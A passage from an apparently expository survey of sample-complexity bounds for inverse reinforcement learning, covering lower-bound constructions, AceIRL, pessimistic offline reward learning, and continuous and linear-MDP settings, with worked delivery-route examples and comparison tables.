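The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits how reliably anyone can detect such a difference. Let P be the distribution of the learner's data in the base problem and Q the distribution when there is a hidden action. For any rule that decides between them,

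P(reporting a hidden action) + Q(missing it) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P, Q))

The KL divergence is the average number of queries N at the place in question, multiplied by the divergence of a single query, for which Metelli and colleagues use the bound 8ε′². Each error on the left may have a probability of at most δ. Solving for N gives

N ≥ log(1/(4δ)) / (8ε′²)

which is of order H² log(1/δ)/ε². With ε′ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it is 161 queries. In the base problem, the learner has to rule out a hidden action at every possible place. There are 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 places in the example, so it needs about 17,400 queries in total. Multiplying by the number of places in the general formula gives H³SA log(1/δ)/ε².

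### Tilted probabilities and the extra factor of S

The hidden action affects a single probability. To make the learner need samples for all S probabilities, Metelli and colleagues adapted a construction from reward-free exploration, a problem in which the learner samples the environment before it knows the reward. The waiting state and the fan-out remain, but there are now as many final states as branch states. This number, D, is about S/2.

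The expert's action leads to each final state with probability 1/D. Every other action, at each branch state and step, has its own list v of D signs, half of them +1 and half −1. The signs tilt the probabilities, so that the action leads to final state k with probability

(1 + ε′v_k)/D

For example, with four final states, ε′ = 0.2 and v = (+1, +1, −1, −1), the probabilities are 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20.

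Suppose that five steps remain and the final states have rewards −1, −1, 1 and 1 per step, the opposite of v. The tilted action then earns −1 on average from the final states, while the expert's action earns 0, so a feasible reward can give the tilted action up to 1 more immediately. But if the true signs are (+1, −1, +1, −1), the tilted action also earns 0 from the final states, and a reward that gives it this extra immediate amount is not feasible. Confusing two lists of signs therefore leads to errors in the feasible set.

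The error is large only if the two lists differ in many entries. Each list has only a limited number of others close to it, so a packing argument gives at least 2^(D/5) lists, any two of which differ in at least a sixteenth of their entries. The feasible sets of any two are then at least ε′(H − h*)/32 apart, and setting ε′ = 64ε/(H − H̄ − 2) makes this distance at least 2ε.

Fano's inequality, which also gave the lower bound of 2021, says that identifying one of K equally likely problems takes about log K units of information. Here log K is at least (D/5) log 2, so it grows in proportion to the number of states. A single query provides at most 2ε′² units. For each place, the learner therefore needs at least

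((1 − δ) log K − log 2) / (2ε′²)

queries on average. With 160 final states, ε′ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is 1,063 queries, and with 320 final states it is 2,161. Since ε′ is of order ε/H, the number for each place is of order H²S/ε², and the total is of order H³S²A/ε².

The tilted problems show why the proof of the upper bound had to limit the error for 2^S value functions at once. Each list of signs has a reward that makes the values of the final states follow the same pattern, and the Hausdorff distance requires an accurate answer for all of these rewards. As long as it does, no method of analysis can remove the factor of S.

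An algorithm must handle both families of problems, so it needs at least the larger of the two sample counts. The larger count is at least half their sum, which gives the sum in the theorem's bracket.

### What "matching up to logarithms" leaves open

For S = 10, A = 4, H = 12, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem's formula gives about 29,000 samples. US-IRL uses about 286,000 times as many. Most of this ratio comes from the leading constants, not the logarithms. The constants, 8 in the upper bound and 1/1024 in the lower one, differ by a factor of 8,192, while the brackets, 150 and 4.3, differ by a factor of only 35.

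The figure of 29,000 is also more than the proof supports for this example. The paper states the bound for tilted problems only for at least 16 states and 131 steps, although the main theorem allows 9 and 12. With 12 steps and ε = 0.1, the tilt ε′ would have to be 1.6, which makes some probabilities negative. The printed constants are also too large. The theorem adds the two bounds without halving the sum, and working through the proof for the tilted problems gives a constant of about 1/2,000,000 for large S, A and H, instead of the printed 1/5,120. The rate is unaffected, but in the example only the hidden-action problems give a valid bound, which is 17,400.

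That number is easy to improve. The exact divergence of one query is about 2ε′², a quarter of the bound used in the proof, so the learner needs four times as many queries to notice the hidden action. Choosing ε′ separately for each step, as 2ε/(H − h*), and allowing hidden actions up to step 11 raises the number further. With these changes, the same argument gives about 206,000 samples.

| Calculation for the example | Samples |
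|---|---|
| Lower bound, hidden-action problems as in the proof | 17,400 |
| Lower bound, formula in the theorem | 29,000 |
| Lower bound, hidden-action problems with the two improvements | 206,000 |
| Upper bound, number of queries fixed in advance | 0.98 billion |
| Upper bound, US-IRL | 8.3 billion |

Even the best of these bounds differ by a factor of almost 5,000, so the theory doesn't establish whether this particular problem needs a million queries or a billion. It does predict how the number of samples grows with the size of the problem. If the horizon doubles, for instance, the number rises about eightfold.

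### Putting the inverse and the ordinary problem in the same unit

The 2023 bounds look close to those for ordinary reinforcement learning, but they measure the error in the reward. Keeping the policy loss below ε by way of the reward takes a reward error of at most ε/(2H), which raises the upper bound to the order of

H⁵SA/ε² × (S + log(1/δ))

When the reward is known, a learner with a generative model needs about H⁴SA/ε² samples. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the simplest method, estimating the transition probabilities and solving the resulting MDP, achieves the optimal rate at every level of accuracy. IRL therefore seems to need an extra factor of H and, at ordinary confidence levels, an extra factor of S.

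Metelli and colleagues did not prove a lower bound to compare with the H⁵. Under their policy-loss criterion, no lower bound is possible on the number of samples needed to learn the transitions once the learner knows the expert's policy. The criterion requires every reward in the true set to have a counterpart in the estimated set, and vice versa, but one reward in each set can serve as the counterpart for every reward in the other. In the estimated set, this is the reward for copying the expert, which always belongs to that set. Its optimal policies only take actions that the expert takes, so they lose nothing under any truly feasible reward. In the true set, it is the zero reward, since no policy loses anything under it. The Hausdorff distance, measured by policy loss, is therefore zero before the learner has sampled any transitions.

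A more useful requirement concerns each reward in the estimated set separately. Under that reward and the true dynamics, how much worse is the expert's policy than the best one? For a truly feasible reward the answer is zero. In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues made this shortfall the object of estimation, and proved that estimating it to within ε for all rewards at once takes at least on the order of

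H³SA/ε² × (S + log(1/δ))

episodes. They also gave an algorithm that matches this number up to logarithms. Their proof reuses both the hidden action and the tilted probabilities. It adds a state to which the expert goes at once and where it stays, so that knowing the expert's behaviour reveals nothing about the rest of the environment.

This formula is the same as the one from 2023, but it counts episodes of H steps instead of single queries, and its ε is an error in total reward. A learner with a generative model can simulate an episode with H queries, so it needs at most about H⁴SA/ε² × (S + log(1/δ)) queries.

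The same samples also provide a guarantee for the estimated feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues point out that RF-Express, an algorithm for reward-free exploration, estimates the dynamics accurately enough to predict the total reward of every policy under every reward function. The expert is optimal under the estimated dynamics for any reward in the estimated set. If all the predictions are within ε/2 of the truth, the expert is therefore at most ε worse than the best policy for that reward under the true dynamics. Bounding the reward error first adds a factor of H that this guarantee doesn't need. However, that approach limits the shortfall in every state, while the direct argument covers only episodes that begin in the usual initial state.

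### Where the inverse problem is harder

With everything measured in episodes and total reward, the table compares the orders of the lower bounds for inverse and ordinary reinforcement learning. The bounds apply when transition probabilities can differ from step to step. Known algorithms match all of them up to logarithmic factors.

| Task | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Find a good policy for one known reward | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² |
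| Estimate the expert's shortfall under one given reward | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Explore first, then find a good policy for any reward | H³SA (S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Estimate the expert's shortfall under every reward | H³SA (S + log(1/δ))/ε² |

The horizon has the same power in every row. Some tasks are harder because they require being right about all rewards at once, and this requirement affects forward and inverse problems equally. With δ = 0.01, the extra S term makes the bound about 3 times as large for 10 states and 218 times as large for 1,000 states.

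*Closing the Log Gap* (October 2026) reports that even when the reward is known, the best guarantees for finding a good policy are still some logarithmic factors above the lower bound. For inverse reinforcement learning, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), an extended version of the 2024 work, gives the same rate for exploration.

In reward-free exploration, algorithms reached the rate in the table before anyone had proved a matching lower bound. The algorithm in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) needed on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, and by 2021 RF-Express had reduced this to the number in the table. The two regimes had already appeared in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which listed a lower bound of SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S) for transitions that do not depend on the step. This bound has no factor of H because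 the paper scales the total reward of an episode to at most 1.

For transitions that can differ from step to step, the best lower bound before 2024 had S/H where the table has S, so a better algorithm might have saved a factor of H when there are many states. Lazzati and colleagues ruled this out by applying the tilted problems to reward-free exploration. Their argument used an extension to many steps of the 2023 construction, part of which had come from that field.

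A learner that has to handle only a few rewards can avoid the factor of S. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this holds even when those rewards are revealed only after exploration. The learner then needs essentially as many samples as when it is given the reward in advance.

This matters for IRL when someone has a shortlist of rewards that might explain the expert's behaviour. If the list contains M rewards and is fixed before sampling, a learner with a generative model can test all of them on the same data by allowing a risk of δ/M for each. That replaces log(1/δ) with log(1/δ) + log M, and log M is only 13.8 for a million candidates. With 100 states, the list would need about 10⁴³ rewards before covering every possible reward took fewer samples.

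## What is lost without a generative model, 2022 to 2024

Most learners have no generative model. Some can only play whole episodes, and others have only a dataset that someone else collected. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers proved sample bounds for both cases. The number of samples grows at almost the same rate as with a generative model, but the guarantees no longer cover states that the learner cannot reach.

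### AceIRL: exploring where the reward is uncertain

In 2022, Lindner and colleagues gave the first sample bound for a learner that can only play episodes and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. They measure accuracy by Q-values at the initial state. For every reward in the true feasible set, the estimated set must contain a reward whose optimal policies in the estimated environment lose at most ε under the true reward and dynamics. The same must hold with the two sets exchanged.

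Their algorithm, AceIRL (Active exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning), keeps a confidence width C for the reward of each action in each state and step. It combines these widths into an error bound E:

E_h(s, a) = C_h(s, a) + Σ p̂_h(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of E_{h+1}(s′, a′)

with a cap at the largest possible value. This is a Bellman equation in which the width replaces the reward, so E is the largest total of widths that any policy can collect. The simpler version, AceIRL Greedy, explores with the policy that collects this total, because that policy goes where the learner knows least. It stops once 4E is at most ε for every action at the initial state. The factor of 4 arises because the proof compares two policies, and errors in both the dynamics and the reward can shift the value of each by up to E.

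Lindner and colleagues proved that AceIRL Greedy needs at most on the order of H⁴Rmax²SA/ε² episodes. Each episode has H steps, so the bound is on the order of H⁵Rmax²SA/ε² samples, the same as their bound for uniform sampling with a generative model.

Exploration requires no extra samples in this comparison because a state that is hard to reach also has little influence on values at the initial state. Suppose that even the best policy for reaching some state gets there in only one episode out of 1,000. After a million episodes, the learner has seen the state about 1,000 times, so its error there is about 32 times as large as in a state it visits in every episode. But no policy can encounter that error in more than one episode out of 1,000, so the rare state contributes about 32 times less to the total error than the state visited in every episode.

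The two learners therefore need samples at the same rate for accuracy at the initial state. With a generative model, uniform sampling stops only when the widths are small everywhere, so its guarantee holds from every state, whereas AceIRL's holds only from the initial state.

### The full algorithm and its experiments

The full version of AceIRL predicts how much the widths will shrink during the next batch of episodes and chooses the exploration policy that minimises the predicted error. It also ignores policies that are clearly poor under the reward that an IRL algorithm has picked so far, much as TRAVEL does. It does both by solving one convex optimisation problem before each batch.

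Lindner and colleagues give a second bound for this version, which divides by the square of the smallest advantage over all states, actions and steps. As printed, this bound is always infinite, because the best action in each state has an advantage of zero, which makes the smallest advantage zero. They describe the advantage as a gap between the best and second-best actions, but their proof uses a condition that must hold for the best action too. TRAVEL's bound avoids this problem by treating each action separately.

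The table extends the earlier comparison of TRAVEL with uniform sampling to include the learners that have to explore. It again shows the average number of samples needed to reach the loss threshold of 0.4. Each batch has 50 episodes in the first two environments and one episode in the others.

| Environment | Uniform, generative model | TRAVEL, generative model | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | AceIRL, full |
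|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Random MDPs | 22 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Chain | 78 | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

In Four Paths, the agent starts where four corridors of ten states meet, and one corridor has a reward at its end. Double Chain is a row of 31 states with the agent in the middle and the reward at one end. An agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the end of a corridor and 15 to reach the end of the chain, whereas a generative model can sample any state with one query. Here the full version of AceIRL used almost six times as many samples as uniform sampling with a generative model. In the random MDPs, any action can lead to any state, and the generative model gave no advantage.

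The equal rates in the theorems therefore leave out a real disadvantage in some environments. Both rates are for the worst case, and neither the papers nor the experiments show that uniform sampling needs as many samples as its bound allows.

Batch size also affected the number of samples needed. With batches of 200 episodes, the full version needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths and 20,400 in Double Chain, close to what random exploration needed in both. AceIRL Greedy's requirement rose to 52,000 and 37,200 samples, respectively. It follows one policy for the whole batch, even after that policy has removed most of the uncertainty it was chosen to reduce.

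### The reward mapping and an objection to AceIRL's measure

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, first circulated in 2023, proposed a different way to compare the true and estimated rewards. The explicit formula turns any values V and penalties ζ into a feasible reward. They call this function from (V, ζ) to rewards the reward mapping. The estimated mapping uses the estimated dynamics and policy, and an algorithm is accurate if both mappings give similar rewards for every choice of V and ζ. (They limit the penalties to the number of steps left. As in the 2023 proof by Metelli and colleagues, this limit should be doubled to include every feasible reward between −1 and 1.)

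The Hausdorff distance compares each reward with the nearest one in the other set. The mapping instead pairs each reward with the one that has the same V and ζ. Zhao and colleagues prove that the resulting distance is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance when both use the same measure for single rewards.

They use their mapping to criticise AceIRL's measure. In their example, every action leads to state 1 in the true environment and to state 2 in the estimated one, and the expert's policy is the same in both. AceIRL's measure gives a distance of 0. With two steps, no penalties, and V equal to 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the true mapping gives a reward of 0 and then 1 for staying in state 1, while the estimated mapping gives 1 at both steps. The totals differ by 1, so the distance between the mappings is at least 1.

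The feasible reward sets in this example are identical, although Zhao and colleagues describe the sets in such examples as far apart. No action affects the next state, so a reward is feasible in either environment exactly when the expert's action has the highest immediate reward. Only the labels V and ζ attached to each reward have changed. The example therefore shows how strict the new measure is as much as it shows the old one's weakness.

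Their proof raises a stronger objection, which is that AceIRL's distance is 0 whenever the true and estimated expert policies agree, however wrong the estimated dynamics are. In the delivery example, suppose the learner has confused the two roads and believes that the back road is punctual with probability 0.8 and the motorway with probability 0.5. A reward of 1 for arriving late and 0 for everything else is then feasible in the estimated problem, because the motorway seems more likely to make the driver late. An agent trained on this reward in the estimated environment takes the motorway, as the expert does, so AceIRL's distance is 0, but an agent trained on the same reward in the real environment takes the back road.

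The two mistakes cancel when the reward is used with the estimated dynamics, but they may not cancel when it is used with other dynamics. Like the policy-loss criterion of 2023, AceIRL's criterion requires no samples of the environment once the learner knows the expert's policy.

Zhao and colleagues also correct the AceIRL bound. The original proof misuses Hoeffding's inequality in the same way as the 2021 proof. For rewards of at most 1, the corrected bound is H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, plus a smaller term for learning the expert's policy if it is random. This bound covers all feasible rewards at once and has one more factor of S than the original. The generative-model baseline uses the same widths and needs the same correction, so the two rates are still equal. The extra factor of S repairs the proof for this algorithm, but it doesn't show that every algorithm meeting the criterion needs that factor.

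### Why the estimated reward should be too low

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot measure error in every state. Zhao and colleagues therefore choose an evaluation policy π and average over the states it visits. For two rewards, their measure is

d^π(r, r̂) = max over steps h of the average of |V_h(s; r) − V_h(s; r̂)|

where V_h is the value of π from step h onwards and s is drawn from the states that π visits at that step. An error in a state that π never reaches counts for nothing.

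This measure ignores errors on actions the evaluation policy never takes, and those errors can do harm if they make the actions look better than they are. Suppose the evaluation policy always takes the motorway, which has a true value of 0.8, and the back road has a true value of 0.7. An estimate of 0.8 for the motorway and 1 for the back road has no error under this measure, but an agent trained on it takes the back road and loses 0.1. If the estimate for the back road were −5, the agent would stay on the motorway and lose nothing.

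Zhao and colleagues therefore also require r̂ to be no higher than r for every state, action and step. Let π* be optimal for r and π̂ optimal for r̂, and suppose that the measure for π* is at most ε. Then

return of π̂ under r ≥ return of π̂ under r̂ ≥ return of π* under r̂ ≥ return of π* under r − ε

The first inequality holds because r̂ is never too high, the second because π̂ is optimal for r̂, and the third because r̂ is accurate where π* goes. The loss is therefore at most ε, even if r̂ is inaccurate where π̂ goes.

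Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), achieves this by subtracting a penalty b from the estimated reward. Without constants and a small correction, the penalty after n observations of an action is of the order of

√(log N × variance of the next V / n) + H log N / n

with a cap of order H, where N describes how many rewards the guarantee has to cover. If the dataset contains no back-road trips, the penalty for the back road reaches the cap.

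The penalty uses the variance of the next state's value. Metelli and colleagues could not use this variance in 2021 because the value function V depended on an unknown reward. In the reward mapping, every reward comes with its own V, so the learner can estimate the variance from the data.

Pessimism also changes which behavior the reward favors. If V and ζ are zero, the true mapping gives zero reward everywhere, so every policy is equally good. RLP instead returns −b, which penalizes actions less the more often they appear in the data. An agent trained on this reward will tend to choose the actions that are common in the dataset, whether or not the expert preferred them.

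### The offline bound, C* and log N

In the offline setting, the dataset consists of K episodes from some behaviour policy. At each visited state, the learner also sees either an action drawn from the expert's policy or whether the expert ever takes the action in the data. The behaviour policy could be a trainee whom the expert corrects, or the expert itself. RLP meets both requirements, closeness and pessimism, with on the order of

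H⁴ S C* log N / ε²

episodes when ε is small. If the learner sees sampled actions from a random expert, there is another term that grows as 1/ε and depends on the smallest probability with which the expert takes any of its actions.

The concentrability coefficient C* measures how well the data cover the evaluation policy. For each state, action and step, we divide the probability that the evaluation policy visits it by the probability that the behaviour policy does. C* is an upper bound on the sum of these ratios divided by HS. If the data come from a deterministic expert that is also the evaluation policy, every ratio is 1 and C* can be 1.

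In the delivery example, suppose we want to evaluate the policy that takes the back road. There are three states and two steps, so HS = 6. We can assume both policies hand over the parcel in the same way.

| Share of back-road trips in the data | Ratio at the depot | Ratios on time and late | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 0.77 and 1.43 | 0.70 |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 0.63 and 2.46 | 17.2 |
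| None | infinite | 0.63 and 2.50 | infinite |

The other new factor, log N, measures the variety of rewards that the guarantee must cover. N is the number of value functions needed so that every V in the chosen family is within ε/H of one of them. For a list of 1,000 rewards, log N is at most 6.9. For all possible rewards with S = 10, H = 12 and ε = 0.1, we need 1,440 grid points for the value of each state, so log N is about 73. When covering all possible rewards, log N grows in proportion to S, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the bound becomes H⁴S²C*/ε². The bound with a generative model has the same S² factor at ordinary confidence levels.

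The bound shrinks by a factor of H if the evaluation policy is the expert's and all rewards in the family are at most 1 in absolute value. In that case, the proof uses the variance argument from ordinary reinforcement learning. With data from the expert alone, RLP needs on the order of H³S log N/ε² episodes. The leading term has no factor of A because the measure gives no weight to actions the expert avoids.

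### The online bound and what remains between the bounds

When the learner can play its own episodes, it can choose a behaviour policy that covers every other policy reasonably well. Zhao and colleagues' online algorithm, Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE), finds one with an existing method for reward-free exploration and then runs RLP on the episodes it collects. For any evaluation policy, the resulting coefficient is at most of order A. Replacing C* with A in the offline bound gives

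H⁴ S A log N / ε²

episodes, and the guarantee now holds for all evaluation policies at once. With log N of order S, this is also the order of the corrected AceIRL bound, but for a measure that does detect errors in the dynamics.

The theorem applies only when ε is at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for S = 10, A = 4 and H = 12. The number of episodes in the exploration phase grows as √K, multiplied by large powers of H, S and A, and the stated rate holds only when K is so large that this number is negligible compared with K. The theorem therefore gives no direct guarantee for any accuracy that someone might want in practice.

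Zhao and colleagues proved lower bounds for both settings, for algorithms that succeed with probability at least 2/3 and must cover all rewards:

| Setting | Upper bound, all rewards | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | H⁴S²C*/ε² | H²SC* min(S, A)/ε² |
| Online | H⁴S²A/ε² | H³SA min(S, A)/ε² |

If there are at least as many actions as states, the bounds differ by a factor of H² offline and H online, ignoring logarithms. Most problems have more states than actions, which widens the gap by another factor of S/A, or 250 for a problem with 1,000 states and 4 actions. Zhao and colleagues attribute the minimum of S and A in the lower bound to technicalities in how they construct the hard problems, and leave open whether S could replace it.

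They conclude that IRL is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning, because the offline rate resembles the known rate for standard reinforcement learning apart from log N. They also extend the guarantees to a second environment if it is similar enough to the first.

### What a fixed dataset can establish

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, object that Zhao and colleagues kept the feasible set from the online setting. That set contains only rewards under which the expert is optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. They replace it with the larger set of all rewards under which the expert earns the highest total reward from the usual starting point.

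Even this set cannot be learned from partial data, because it depends on the outcomes of actions missing from the dataset. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two sets that a learner can estimate. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that explain the expert under every transition model consistent with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those that do so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter pair can be learned.

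In the delivery example, suppose the data contain only motorway trips, and the learner knows that the back road also ends in a handover but not how often it is on time. If q is that unknown probability, the motorway is optimal when

x − y + (0.8 − q)(g − b) ≥ 0

For the driver's true reward (x = 0, y = 0.2, g = 1, b = 0), the left side is 0.6 − q, so the condition holds exactly when q is at most 0.6. The true reward is therefore in the super-feasible set but not in the sub-feasible one, and no number of motorway trips can show whether the condition holds.

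A reward in the sub-feasible set must satisfy the inequality for every q between 0 and 1, including q = 0.8, where it becomes x ≥ y, so the motorway itself must be at least as rewarding as the back road. Lazzati and colleagues prove more generally that, when the data come from a deterministic expert, every reward that is certain to be feasible gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. They call this a "bitter lesson" because it brings IRL close to copying the expert. A driver who dislikes tolls but pays them to arrive on time can't have a reward of this kind. The restriction disappears once the learner knows where the other action leads, provided it leads somewhere different from the expert's action.

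Their first algorithm, IRLO, estimates both sets by treating the observed frequencies as true. Its error measure averages the difference between rewards over the behaviour data and adds the largest difference outside them. The required number of behaviour episodes is of the order of

H³ Z log(1/δ) (log(1/δ) + S_max) / ε²

plus the number needed to observe everything the behaviour policy can reach. Z counts the combinations of state, action and step in its reach, and S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. Z is at most SAH, so the worst case has H⁴. The separate dataset of expert episodes has a size that does not depend on ε, because it only has to show what the expert does in each state it reaches.

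Their second algorithm, PIRLO, is pessimistic about sets of rewards instead of individual rewards. It shrinks the estimated sub-feasible set and enlarges the super-feasible one to allow for all transition models close to the observed frequencies. With high probability, every reward in the shrunken set makes the expert exactly optimal. Zhao and colleagues guarantee only that the expert is nearly optimal, and only if the data cover its policy. PIRLO's stronger guarantee adds a term to its bound that contains H⁶ and the inverse of the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits anything on the expert's path.

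A user can give PIRLO a candidate reward and learn whether it is feasible, infeasible, or impossible to classify from the data. Lazzati and colleagues tested this on highway driving data with a reward that people can interpret. They did not prove lower bounds, so it is unknown whether either algorithm uses more data than necessary.

In 2025, Lazzati and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with a best and a worst case for how well the reward explains the expert. For the driver's true reward, the motorway's shortfall is 0 in the best case and 0.4 in the worst, which occurs if the back road is always on time and so has a value of 1.2.

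### Low average error and high loss

A worst-case guarantee still holds under a visitation shift, in which a policy trained on the learned reward visits states that the data did not cover. If every reward is accurate to within u, the earlier bound of 2Hu on the loss applies whichever states the policy visits.

A small average error over the data gives no such protection by itself. Suppose there is a third way to make the delivery, a closed road that always makes the driver late and has a reward of −1. It accounts for one trip in 1,000 in the data. A learned reward that gives the closed road 1 instead of −1 and is correct everywhere else has an average error of 0.002. Under this reward, the closed road has a total of 1 and the motorway 0.8, so an agent trained on it always takes the closed road, and the error affects every trip instead of one in 1,000. The agent's true total is −1, which is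 1.8 less than it would get on the motorway and the largest loss possible in this problem.

The average can still give a guarantee if it is small enough compared with the rarest action in the data. An error at a pair that appears with probability ρ contributes ρ times its size to the average, so no error at a covered pair can exceed the average divided by ρ_min, the smallest non-zero probability. Lazzati and colleagues use this to prove, in their offline paper, that

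loss ≤ 2 × average error / ρ_min

where the average errors are summed over the steps, and both sides are relative to the largest reward. The dynamics must stay the same, and any error on pairs missing from the data must be added in full. In the example, ρ_min is 0.001 and the bound is 4, compared with the actual loss of 1.8. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be at most 0.00005.

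A learner with a generative model can avoid this problem by querying all SA pairs equally often at each step. Then ρ_min is 1/(SA), or 1/40 with 10 states and 4 actions. In the delivery example, if each of the three roads made up a third of the queries, the same mistake about the closed road would give an average error of 0.67 instead of 0.002.

When the learner can't choose its data, pessimism reduces the coverage it needs. An ordinary estimate has to be accurate for every policy the agent might prefer, while an estimate that is never too high only has to be accurate for one good policy. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) finds the same difference for one-step decisions with a learned reward. The guarantee for a greedy policy depends on coverage of all the policies under consideration, while the guarantee for a pessimistic policy depends only on coverage of the best one. However, pessimism requires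 knowing the policy that collected the data and having a useful bound on how far the class of reward models is from the truth, since a crude bound makes the penalty crude too.

Assuming a particular form for the value function does not remove the need for coverage either. *A Tutorial* (2025), on ordinary offline reinforcement learning, describes a lower bound of order (d/2)^H samples for problems with d features, even when the data cover all the features. With d = 10 and H = 12, that is about 244 million samples.

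## Large state spaces and imperfect experts, 2021 to 2026

Most of the bounds so far grow with the square of the number of states. A road network can have millions of states, and a robot arm with continuous joint angles has infinitely many. A useful bound for such problems must depend on something smaller than the number of states, and that requires assumptions about how states resemble each other. The bounds also assume an optimal expert, but real demonstrators make mistakes. Between 2021 and 2026, theorists tried to address both limitations.

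### Smooth dynamics instead of a table of states

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) gave what was, to their knowledge, the first IRL algorithm for continuous states with a proven sample bound. The state is a number between −1 and 1, and the reward depends only on the state. The learner has a generative model of the environment and already knows the expert's policy.

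They assume that a fixed list of basis functions φ₁, φ₂, … can describe the transitions of each action:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ φ_i(s′) Z_ij φ_j(s)

where the sum runs over all i and j. The basis functions are orthonormal, which means that the product of two different ones integrates to 0 and the square of each integrates to 1. Suitably scaled sines and cosines are an example. The coefficients Z_ij take the place of the table of transition probabilities.

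To estimate a coefficient, the learner draws s uniformly from the interval, samples s′ and computes 2φ_i(s′)φ_j(s). The average of this number over many queries approaches Z_ij, because orthonormality cancels all the other terms. The learner does this for the first k basis functions and sets the remaining coefficients to zero. The proof measures error by adding up the k errors in a row of the table, so each coefficient has to be accurate to within ε/k. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes

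n ≥ (8k²/ε²) log(2k²/δ)

queries for each action.

The learner then finds a reward with much the same linear programme as Komanduru and Honorio's in 2019. It can't check infinitely many states, so it requires the expert's action to be better by a margin on a grid of points with spacing c, and relies on smoothness for the states in between. If some reward separates the expert's action from the others by at least β everywhere, the number of queries for each action is of the order of

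k² log(kA/δ) / ((β − cρ)² (½ − γΔ)⁴)

ρ limits how quickly the margin changes with the state, and Δ limits the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in any row. Apart from constants, this bound resembles the 2019 bound, with k in place of the number of possible next states.

The theorem also requires Δ to be below 1/(2γ). Transition probabilities integrate to 1, so if the basis contains a constant function, one of its coefficients must be exactly 1. In that case Δ is at least 1, and the theorem only covers discount factors below one half, or an effective horizon of less than two steps. One of the paper's experiments used γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45, which is outside the theorem's conditions, but the number of samples still grew with k² as predicted.

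The required k depends on how smooth the dynamics are. For sines and cosines and a suitable bound on the sixth derivative of the transition density, k² only has to grow as 1/β, which gives a total of order log(1/(βδ))/β³ samples. With several coordinates, the numbers of basis functions multiply, so 15 for each of six coordinates become 15⁶, or about 11 million. Dexter and colleagues think it unlikely that any method avoids this exponential growth in general, but they avoid it when the state splits into small groups of coordinates that evolve independently. The learner can then solve each group separately and add up the rewards.

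*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) allows continuous actions too. It uses costs instead of rewards and assumes that a small change in the state or action changes the cost and the distribution of the next state only slightly. Its relaxed feasible set contains exactly the costs under which the expert is within (2 − γ)ε/(1 − γ) of optimal, which is 11ε when γ = 0.9. It excludes constant costs by requiring the disadvantage, integrated over all states and actions, to equal 1, but a cost that penalizes departing from the expert's actions still meets this requirement.

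Their method builds the cost and the value function from chosen basis functions and checks the infinitely many constraints at randomly drawn points. One part of the error bound is proportional to the distance between the true functions and the best combinations of basis functions, and more samples don't reduce this part.

### Linear dynamics and the cost of learning the expert's policy

A linear MDP is the usual first model for large state spaces in ordinary reinforcement learning. It describes each state-action pair by d known numbers, called features, and assumes that transitions and rewards are linear in them:

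p_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ φ_i(s, a) μ_{h,i}(s′) and r_h(s, a) = Σ φ_i(s, a) θ_{h,i}

The sums run over the d features, and the learner knows neither μ nor θ. If the features are non-negative and add up to 1, for example, every action leads to a mixture of the same d distributions over next states, in known proportions. Data from one state then help predict what happens in others, and the number of samples can depend on d instead of S.

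In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues showed that this structure also makes it possible to learn the feasible set if the learner knows the expert's policy. The feasible set here contains only rewards that are linear in the features. Their algorithm needs at most on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states. If the learner must also learn the expert's policy, it needs on the order of S expert queries, even with a generative model and a deterministic expert.

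Lazzati and colleagues gave a short proof in 2025 that works for any measure of distance between sets. In terms of deliveries, suppose there are S depots, and at each one the driver chooses once between the motorway and the back road. The only feature is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back road. The motorway therefore has the same reward θ, between −1 and 1, at every depot, and the back road has a reward of 0. Because there is only one step, the dynamics don't matter.

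If the driver takes the motorway from every depot, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the driver takes the back road from just one depot, that depot rules out a positive θ and the others rule out a negative one, so only the zero reward is feasible. The largest distance from a reward in either feasible set to the nearest reward in the other is 1. A learner that has queried 999,999 of a million depots and received the answer "motorway" every time still doesn't know which set is correct.

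The 2025 theorem gives a lower bound of S queries. A learner that chooses depots at random can risk skipping a few, but the same argument shows that it still needs (1 − 2δ)S queries, or 900,000 when δ = 0.05. The features don't help because they describe the environment and the reward, not what the expert does in states the learner hasn't queried. The result also holds for any broader class of problems that contains the linear MDPs, and for an expert whose suboptimality is within known limits.

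### Scoring a reward by the expert's shortfall

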